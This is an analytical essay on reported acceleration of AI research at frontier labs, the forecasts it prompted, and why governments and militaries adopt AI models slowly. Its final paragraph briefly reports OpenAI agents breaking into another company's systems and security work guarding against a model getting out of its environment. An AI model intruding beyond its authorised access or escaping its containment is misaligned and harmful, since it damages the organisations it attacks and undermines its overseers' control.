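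In September 2026, OpenAI published its own account of how far it had automated AI research, which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, while keeping it safe and aligned with human intentions. So a second frontier company thinks it is on the same path. But this is again a company describing itself, without an outside estimate, like the one METR made for Anthropic, of whether automation is making its models improve faster.

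### One company or the whole industry?

When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, making the comparison misleading.

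The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, which Epoch AI connects with the arrival of reasoning models. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October of that year. If automated research had since doubled the pace of the whole frontier again, the best models would now be improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024, but nostalgebraist points out that they aren't. Anthropic's new pace is only somewhat faster than the one OpenAI had already reached, and Anthropic has taken the lead because of that difference.

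Combining companies' figures can also make the industry seem to accelerate when no company has. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. A trend line through the best AI scores has the same weakness, since it follows one company for a while and then another.

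A government trying to keep up has to match the best company's AI, so acceleration at a single company widens the capability gap as long as that company leads. The size of the acceleration determines how much faster the government has to adopt. The agency in the earlier example had to halve its 18-month adoption delay to make up for an acceleration of about 1.9x. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, its gap grows from 22.5 points to 31.5, and cutting the delay to about 13 months brings it back to 22.5. That sounds like an ambitious reform of procurement, though much easier than cutting the delay to nine months.

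This evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI warned that the 2024 acceleration may have been smaller for work that is harder to check, and METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. Better tests may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. So it is quite possible that the models have improved twice as fast at fixing code and proving theorems but much less at tasks like judging a diplomatic cable.

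### What happened to the forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report, which was the biggest single reason for the change. Its November update unanimously forecasts that the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which AI research is fully automated, will arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The update gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Using METR's estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculate that the real acceleration is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

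The group's forecast dates have shifted considerably. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI fully automating AI research during 2027. By December 2025 the group had a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the model behind the scenario had. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's inputs to the simple rule described earlier implied an Automated Coder in about May 2028, and he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. He was the most bullish member of the group. By November 2026, all of their forecasts had returned to 2027.

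They reached the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
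| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last method, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. In the typical simulation they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. When the forecasters also required a speedup of only 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the growth in most of those simulations.

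The other four methods don't allow for automation speeding up the research further, so in that respect they are conservative. But the agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of those data, and if Anthropic's trend changed for the reason that nostalgebraist suggests, most of the dates would be too early for the same reason. The forecasters wrote the update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors, although they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also couldn't confidently explain why their model had failed to predict such a large acceleration. It is reasonable to change a forecast a lot after a surprise of this size, but it is harder to know how much when the cause is unclear.

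Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, because people at the companies had been saying for months that research was speeding up. He was more surprised that well-informed outsiders had expected so little. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. That counts somewhat in favour of their result, because they were probably not just finding what they were looking for.

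Davidson accepts that full automation now looks closer. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating all the way to superintelligence. Anthropic reached a speedup of roughly 2x mainly by adding AI labour, without running short of chips for experiments. This refutes the most pessimistic economists, who thought extra labour would hardly help, but not the more plausible view that a chip shortage will slow progress later, when labour is even more abundant. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case no amount of research could make up for the missing chips.

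The disagreement about what follows full automation is of limited importance to a slow institution, which would already be behind by then. If the forecasters are right that AI will take over AI research at the end of 2027, an agency that takes 18 months to adopt new models will still be using models from the first half of 2026 when that happens.

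## Why might institutions adopt AI slowly however good it gets?

The agency in the earlier examples takes 18 months to start using a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most institutions to need much longer than that to get real value from AI, and they don't think better models would speed this up much. They argued this in April 2025, in the essay that gave the normal-technology camp its name. They call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, meaning that it will transform economies and societies, but over decades, because the main obstacles lie outside the models.

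The argument has three premises. The first is that methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. The second is that the harm errors can do slows the use of AI wherever the stakes are high. The third is that organisations have to restructure around a technology before they benefit from it.

### From a better method to a useful product

Sometimes a better method becomes a better product with little extra work. Large language models, for example, have made it nearly trivial to build a translation app. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this doesn't happen where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the real world well. As self-driving software improved, cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software further. But each round could only be a little more ambitious than the last, because a crash might kill someone.

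The software entrepreneur Steve Newman illustrates the contrast in *Lab vs. Life*, his analysis of the essay, by comparing AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars had been in development for about twenty years when he wrote, and the company still didn't offer rides on freeways or in snow.

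Much of what an AI would need to know to do a job is unwritten. It exists as habits, trade secrets and an understanding of how a particular office works, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation. Privacy rules can stop it from using what it learned in one organisation at another.

### Why high-stakes uses wait

The evidence about the consequences of errors comes mostly from software that makes decisions about people, such as criminal risk scores and predictions of child abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 such applications and found none that used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables.

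"AI as Normal Technology" attributes slow adoption largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that testers don't foresee. The health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on what doctors already knew. Laws such as the EU AI Act add formal requirements to institutions' own caution.

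The list of 50 is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it looks, because an institution that keeps an old method is behind only if a new one would work better. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that some human affairs are nearly unpredictable however good the forecaster, so a parole board, for example, might gain very little from using a transformer.

The sepsis case is more persuasive. It also raises the question of whether this obstacle would disappear if models became reliable. It would shrink, but not to nothing, because someone still has to establish that they are reliable. A rule of thumb in statistics gives the number of trials, all without a failure, that testers need to be 95% confident that a system is good enough:

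trials needed ≈ 3 / acceptable failure rate

If an agency can accept one serious failure in 10,000 uses, it needs about 30,000 trials without a serious failure to be 95% confident that a system meets that standard. At 100 real cases a day, that takes 300 days. Even a perfect system would take that long to test, because the testers don't know it's perfect. If the developer releases a new model every four months, two newer ones will be out by the time the agency finishes testing the first. Simulations and old records can speed up testing, though Epic's tool shows the risk of relying on them.

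### How factories adopted electricity

The essay's main evidence that organisations have to change before a technology pays is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied.

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but most factories still ran on steam at the turn of the century. One large engine turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines below through belts, as Newport describes in *On the Dynamo and Email*. Electric motors supplied only about 5% of factory power in 1900, according to You On AI's *The Electric Motor Transition*.

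From the mid-1890s until about 1920, factories that switched to electricity mostly used a "group drive", in which an electric motor turned the shaft for a group of machines. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this added the cost of the motors to an otherwise unchanged plant, so adopting electricity could make a business look less productive. Many owners reasonably concluded that electricity wasn't worth much.

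The better design was a small motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of wherever the shafts ran. But that meant redesigning the building, giving workers more autonomy, and hiring and training them differently. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so firms across many industries had to experiment. Electricity supplied about half of factory power by around 1920, nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened. Buteau notes that productivity growth across the economy didn't accelerate until electricity had reached that share.

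Some of the delay in electrifying factories has no close parallel in AI. Power stations had to be built, electricity had to get cheap, and owners were reluctant to scrap working steam plants. A ministry can reach a frontier model over its existing internet connection. But factories gained little from buying motors until they reorganized around them, and that does carry over to AI. An office that uses a chatbot to draft the same memos for the same chain of approvals resembles a factory with group drive, where electric motors still ran groups of machines through shafts and belts.

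The 40 years also measure how long electricity took to spread, not how far behind each factory was. Once a factory had a motor on each machine, fitting a better motor was a small job. An institution that has rebuilt a process around AI may likewise be able to swap in new models quickly. So even if AI takes decades to spread, institutions that have already rebuilt could adopt each new model with a delay of only a few months, unless it needs a year of tests.

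### Does rapid consumer use refute the argument?

Chatbots are the obvious counterexample to slow adoption. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

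Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered an earlier version of this objection. The study estimated that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years, compared with 20% for the PC within three. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a PC was expensive while a chatbot is cheap or free to try, and that the comparison doesn't count hours of use. They think that by some measures generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC.

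Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from medicine in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included uses like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the feeling that AI is spreading much faster than the internet did isn't just an illusion, because new capabilities now reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

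The right measure for institutions is how intensively people use AI, since an official who asks a chatbot one question a week barely changes what a ministry can do. But these figures date from 2024, when AI could do much less unsupervised work, and they can't show that use will stay shallow as models improve. Use deepened at Anthropic, where engineers wrote their own code in 2023 and had Claude write most of it in 2026, largely because the models got better.

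A young software company is the easiest case because its staff understand the product, it has few old routines to dismantle, and it can undo most mistakes easily. Still, three years is far less than 40, so adoption doesn't always take decades.

Newman suggests two other ways AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. It might be flexible enough to adapt to existing jobs, so that organisations wouldn't have to restructure around it. The fast scenarios depend heavily on something like this. A few early adopters, such as startups, lightly regulated countries and companies that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, might also out-compete everyone else. This second argument is a good one for businesses, but it doesn't apply to a tax office, which has no competitors to lose taxpayers to.

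### A limit on research, or only on its effects?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument about slow impacts would apply even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast. They also list reasons why methods might not improve that fast. AI researchers tend to herd around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer has dominated for most of the last ten years despite its known limitations. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. A shortage of computing power may also hold up new methods.

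These reasons are less convincing than the rest of the essay. The pace of improvement at Anthropic has roughly doubled without any obvious successor to the transformer. On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrives, and METR has published nothing that contradicts that.

Newman also draws out a stronger version of the argument. If models can learn many skills only by doing real work, each round of progress has to wait for people to widely deploy the models from the previous one, so slow adoption would slow down research as well. This may well be true of law or diplomacy, but it is much less plausible for AI research, where all three premises are weakest. AI experiments produce results in hours or weeks, failed ones waste computing time but kill no one, no regulator has to approve them, and the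 company that builds the tool also uses it.

The normal-technology argument, if it's right, is a reason to expect research to outrun adoption. Research would speed up where adoption is easiest, while everyone else remained slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that this gap would matter much, because they think AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. They make an exception for misuse because, as they wrote in their newsletter in May 2026, an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

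Cotra and Narayanan's April 2025 debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, shows the disagreement most clearly. Narayanan predicted that the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Cotra replied that they were asking different questions. She said the most conservative professions determine when the last job changes, but she wanted to know where the first explosive consequences would appear. She added that people who use AI to cause harm won't wait for regulators to approve it.

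She then asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the companies and finding that they deferred to AI across broad areas of work, let it lead teams and trusted it to move significant sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic gave outsiders a partial view inside the company, but its public findings are about how much AI speeds up research. They don't show whether AI runs teams or handles the company's money, so outsiders can't yet tell whether his test has been met. Narayanan also said he would be impressed by AI that learned a messy real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, almost entirely in a lab.

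Evidence of this kind is useful because news about capabilities can't settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide to the essay that neither a breakthrough tomorrow nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They describe its core as almost tautological to anyone who shares their view of how technology affects society.

They have become more open about one way their thesis could fail. In September 2025, they acknowledged in a footnote to the guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, the condition was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, but added that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone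 out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation to study both the prospects of self-improvement and the bottlenecks to adoption. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

This is a significant concession, because the original argument was supposed to hold however fast methods improved. Self-improvement would seem to undermine it only if very capable AI could also remove some of the outside obstacles.

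### The aircraft carrier and adoption capacity

"AI as Normal Technology" says almost nothing about armies. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their discussion of arms races, saying that it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need a deeper analysis. People who cite the essay to predict that armed forces will adopt AI slowly are therefore going further than Narayanan and Kapoor did.

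In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz applies his adoption-capacity theory to AI. The theory holds that two things determine how fast a military innovation spreads and who gains from it. The first is the money it takes, which depends mainly on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology has commercial uses that make it cheaper and more widely available. The second is how much an armed force has to change to use the innovation well. Change is hardest when it threatens what the force sees as its main task or the status of the people who run it.

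The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its officers at first saw carriers as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which were less committed to battleships, realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that attacked on its own, and this transformed naval warfare. Britain had the money and the head start, but using carriers this way would have made battleships less important, and its admirals had built their careers on battleships.

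Militaries that knew carriers were valuable also struggled to learn to use them. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only beginning to get good at it, because launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is extremely difficult.

Horowitz contrasts two American projects to show how this applies to AI and robotics. Project Maven, which used image recognition to analyse drone footage, was relatively easy to adopt because it sped up work the military already did and threatened nobody important. But the military declined to fund production of the X-47B, a drone that could autonomously take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. Horowitz attributes that decision to bureaucratic resistance. The same armed force can therefore adopt AI quickly for one purpose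 and very slowly for another.

He was writing about narrow AI, before chatbots, and couldn't tell whether the most important military AI would come from companies or from secret defence research. So far, frontier models have come from companies. That lowers the financial barrier, because a government can rent a model that someone else paid to train. It also means that any one country will find it harder to keep an advantage, since rivals can buy or copy similar products. If money is no longer the main obstacle, organisational change should mostly determine who adopts well.

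On this theory, better AI might even make adoption harder. Almost any armed force would welcome a model that helps analysts sort images, but one that could plan or fly an air campaign threatens the pilots who run the air force. As AI improves, more of its best uses will be disruptive in this way, and an armed force that adopts only the comfortable ones will miss more of what AI could do for it.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Horowitz admits that arguments about military culture risk becoming circular, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried. He suggests looking at traits that can be observed beforehand, such as how old the organisation is, how much it spends on research and how broadly it defines its task.

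### Ding's case for spreading over inventing

Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025) reports Jeffrey Ding's argument, from his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. His argument is mainly about whole economies.

One of his cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemicals, the most glamorous of the new science-based industries. But the United States had a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, which helped it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries better than Germany did, and it became the leading economic power. Military strength tends to follow an economic lead of that kind, though after a long delay.

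Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* borrows Ding's term "innovation fallacy" for the mistake of judging a technology's economic effect by its invention instead of its adoption across sectors. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges Ding's influence, so Ding's agreement with it shouldn't count as independent support.

If Ding is right, a country whose best lab is six months ahead may gain less from AI than a country whose hospitals, factories and ministries make good use of last year's models. Much faster research at one company would then matter less. But his theory concerns changes over decades, so it doesn't rule out a small organisation using an exceptional model to do something decisive in a few months, such as breaking into an enemy's networks. That wouldn't require the rest of the economy to adopt anything. The aircraft carrier also changed the balance of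 power at sea while only a few navies knew how to use it.

### Is military AI "abnormal"?

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, thinks armed forces are already adopting AI very quickly. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) opens with two events. On 27 February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had limited military use of its models. Less than 24 hours later, the US military reportedly used Claude at the start of its operations in Iran. Sullivan argues that the pressures that slow AI adoption in companies are weak in war, or even speed adoption up.

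**Competition.** Uncertainty about AI makes a hospital wait, but it gives commanders a reason to hurry, because they prepare for the worst an enemy might do. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using AI with "imperfect alignment". Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI can have their funding reviewed.

A company that deploys a bad product pays for it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the self-driving business, Waymo, which was careful, did better than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks. But when a weapons project fails, taxpayers pay. The Pentagon could sign contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies in 2025, knowing that some of the money might be wasted.

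Civilians can suffer more even when the technology works. Sullivan reports that AI tools let the Israeli military increase the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, more than 700 times the rate. International law requires militaries to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike. If the number of lawful targets rises that much, total civilian deaths can rise enormously without any single strike breaking the rule. In Ukraine, a government-backed programme invites foreign arms companies to test their products at the front, where the companies get almost instant feedback and Ukrainians bear the risk.

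Classification and the state secrets privilege hide AI failures from courts and researchers. A judge can catch a legal citation that a chatbot invented, but nobody outside the Israeli military can check how accurate its targeting tools are, and even insiders may never learn who was in a targeted building.

The best reply to Sullivan is that he describes outside pressures, while most of the obstacles in Horowitz's theory come from inside the organization. Freeing an air force from lawsuits and market discipline doesn't make it want fewer pilots. The Royal Navy had serious rivals, public money and plenty of secrecy, but still treated the aircraft carrier as an accessory to the battleship.

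His examples fit this reply fairly well. Target lists, image analysis and office chatbots mostly speed up work armed forces already did, which is what Horowitz would expect them to adopt first. These uses are important, but an army that adopts them is still some way from having reorganised around AI.

Armies also lack some of the outside pressures that would speed up adoption. A company that uses a technology badly loses customers, and its competitors copy whoever is using it well. An army at peace may not learn for decades whether its approach works, and secrecy can stop one unit from learning from another's failures. Competition between states may not make up for this. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies military technology, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI doesn't meet the standard definition of an arms race because countries aren't spending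 enough on it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he puts AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and calls the rivalry with China an "adoption competition" that depends on organisational culture. But spending is an imperfect guide because software can be cheap compared with ships.

This reply is hardest to defend in the case of Ukraine, whose army learns every day what works and has little reason to protect a peacetime routine that gets soldiers killed. Sullivan is probably right about armies fighting for survival, but less clearly right about armies preparing for a war that may never come.

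Even for those, the reply only concerns how fast armies reorganise. He worries mainly about oversight. An army can be slow to change its structure and promotions but still give AI a role in targeting faster than its lawyers and testers can check the results.

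## How quickly have armed forces adopted AI?

How quickly an armed force adopts AI depends mostly on how much the force has to change to use it. The Pentagon got more than a million people to try a chatbot within months, but took years to make an AI targeting system part of its operations. It also spent over a decade failing to work out how drones and helicopters should fight together. Steckler's study, which the Carnegie Endowment published in August 2026, gives the fullest account of the reasons. He draws on his own service and on interviews with Pentagon officials, people at drone companies and members of Ukraine's armed forces.

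Steckler's main example is autonomous drones, which can navigate and act without human control. They are hard to adopt because a factory has to build each one and a mistake can kill people. He expects software to spread more easily but thinks it will face many of the same obstacles.

### Steckler's eight barriers

The most basic barrier is that the technology may not work well enough yet. Most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that software can't yet replace them. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone. A drone that flew itself wouldn't need the link, but small drones can't carry the computers to do this reliably, so a growing number of units use a fibre-optic cable instead. Enemies will also try to fool the software. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard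 boxes and pretending to be trees.

People's resistance to change, which Steckler calls culture, delayed the US Army by about a decade. In Iraq in 2006, a unit called Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The brigade's commander says that up to 95% of missions succeeded with this pairing, compared with 80% without it. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone. It treated the Shadow as a scout aircraft for helicopter pilots, much as British admirals had treated the aircraft carrier as support for battleships. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, so units began to leave it behind when they deployed.

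The Army kept the pairing until 2025 anyway, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing the end of the programme. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the Shadow. Officers had few ways to report that the pairing was failing and good reasons to say it was working. With AI too, the number of units that have a system can look encouraging for years while hardly anyone finds it useful.

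The Pentagon launched the Replicator programme in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Bureaucracy was a large part of the problem. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that it had suffered from having no budget of its own. Its leaders had wanted to avoid creating new bureaucracy, but the armed services provided the money and insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and warhead.

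Politics can also stop a military from getting rid of equipment it no longer wants. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on one that could cope better with electronic warfare. Congressional appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked this because they aren't satisfied with the plans to replace it.

American industry can't yet make cheap drones in large numbers. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day and relies heavily on cheap Chinese parts, which the United States restricts in its own weapons. One manufacturer said the restrictions make the components for an American drone 100 times as expensive.

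Testing a military system can take longer than building it. The US Navy urgently wanted an unmanned helicopter and gave Northrop Grumman a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout in 2012. It flew in 2013, but the Pentagon didn't clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents then grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it. The accidents suggest that skipping the six years of tests and development wouldn't have helped, though those years look wasteful in hindsight.

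Integration begins once a system reaches a unit, which has to learn how to use it and decide whether to trust it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. That seems sensible for someone under missile attack with no training in the new software, but it left his ship without a tool the Navy had already bought. Replicator had the same problem on a larger scale, because it gave units new drones but no new doctrine (the principles a military teaches its members for fighting and using their equipment).

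The last barrier is oversight, the human decisions that each mission requires. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If a commander takes an hour to approve a strike, a drone that finds the target in a second instead of a minute barely speeds up the mission.

Automated AI research would help with some of these barriers much more than with others. It could ease the technical limits by producing models that interpret images more accurately or run on smaller computers. AI could also draft contracts and simulate tests. But a better model would do little to get funding through an appropriations committee or relieve a shortage of batteries, and it may increase resistance from pilots who think it threatens their jobs. Steckler doesn't estimate how much of the delay each barrier causes, and his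 cases often involve several at once. Replicator suffered from weak industry and rushed testing as well as bureaucracy, so nobody can tell how many drones it would have delivered with its own budget.

### The fast cases

The Pentagon has adopted Maven, its best-known AI system, at an uneven pace. The project began in 2017 and lost Google as a contractor after thousands of the company's employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence and operational data on a single digital map. By March 2026 the military was using it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems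 and was spreading to logistics and budgeting.

The rest of the institution took longer to catch up. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg only decided in March 2026 to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. GovCon Wire reported that this would take effect by the end of September, nine years after the project began. In February, Army instructors were still learning how to teach the system and had yet to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, published by the U.S. Army.

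Adding a new model to Maven was much quicker. The military was using Claude in a war less than three years after Anthropic released the first version in 2023. By then, Maven already had users, data feeds and a place in the chain of command. It was like the factory that had put a motor on every machine and could easily fit a better one.

LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, went from contract to combat in less than a year. SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was being used in the war with Iran by the following year. The company had less to design because it copied Iran's own Shahed drones, and its funding came through a programme that Congress and the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up purchases like this one. It is unclear whether such a small company can produce the drone in large numbers. Because the drone's main advantage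 is its low price, the case is also better evidence of how quickly the military can buy weapons than of how quickly it adopts AI.

Ukraine has changed its testing more than any other country in Steckler's study. Testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years on average before 2022, and can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that they don't worry about fielding something that fails: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

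This is reasonable by the rule of thumb for testing in the previous section. A unit that accepts one dud drone in ten needs only about 30 trials without a failure, which it could fly in a few days. Even unreliable drones can bring large gains. A 2025 report from the think tank CSIS found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300.

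The same approach would be reckless with a fighter jet or a system that chooses whom to kill. Steckler gives the example of the B-29 bomber, which the United States rushed into production during the Second World War before testing was complete. The country lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

In all the fast cases, a war gave someone an urgent reason to want the product. LUCAS and Ukraine's small drones are also cheap, so a failure costs little. Claude was added to a system that people already used, and LUCAS was a copy of a weapon that already worked. None of these cases required the American military to reorganise much before it benefited. Ukraine did have to reorganise, and its leaders resisted small piloted drones at first, but they changed their minds because the alternative was losing more territory.

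### More targets than strikes

Maven also shows that a large gain in speed can have a much smaller effect on a war. By the official figures cited earlier, it raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 with Claude. But the US military struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If these figures are comparable, Maven without Claude could already process about three times as many targets a day as the military struck.

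The extra capacity may still have helped, because commanders with more targets to choose from can choose better ones, and the same work may need fewer analysts. But the number of strikes must have depended on something else, such as aircraft, munitions or what commanders wanted to destroy.

It is also unclear exactly what the AI did. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said a sophisticated group of people drew up target lists "independent of AI". According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he said AI could instead help decide when to hit a target, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI made targeting 50 times as fast, unless "targeting" mostly means the work done after someone picks the target.

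Hitting more targets doesn't necessarily win a war. Steckler compares the bombing of Iran with Vietnam, where the United States flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties and still lost. An air force will usually hit the most valuable targets first, so the thousandth is likely to matter less than the tenth. Even destroying all of them may not make the enemy's government do what the attacker wants. Mistakes can also do strategic harm. A strike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers and is now under formal investigation, though Steckler doesn't attribute it to AI. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), sources also questioned how much impact Maven had made so far.

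AI targeting could still be useful against an enemy whose forces were moving and could hit back, because finding targets quickly might decide a battle. The war with Iran is weak evidence about that kind of war.

### An order to field new models within 30 days

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026) set out the details in a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Hegseth wrote that the department couldn't keep working with models that were "months or years old", and he told its AI office to arrange for the latest frontier models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Officials are to make this a primary criterion when they buy models.

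The memo also created seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One is developing AI agents for managing battles, another is developing new ways of fighting with swarms, and a third aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal.

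These orders mainly target bureaucracy, the barrier a defence secretary can do most about. They can't override Congress or create factories. Hegseth recognised that adding AI to existing work wouldn't be enough, and wrote that the department had to redesign how it operates as if today's AI had always existed. But he set no deadline for that redesign, although he set one measured in days for installing models.

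ChatGPT took far longer than 30 days to reach the Pentagon's AI platform. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that the company would put a custom version on the platform. In June, OpenAI expected it to be ready in early July. It went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. The Department of War had promised Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, for "early 2026", but it arrived on the same day as ChatGPT. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, notes that a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had kept Claude off the platform.

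Security took up much of that time. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former official called the preparation "arduous". The Pentagon had to find computing power, build an environment separate from the commercial product, and keep track of what each user may see. While one agency built this environment, the National Security Agency looked for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The autumn's cyberattacks, and the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July, suggest that this work is worthwhile.

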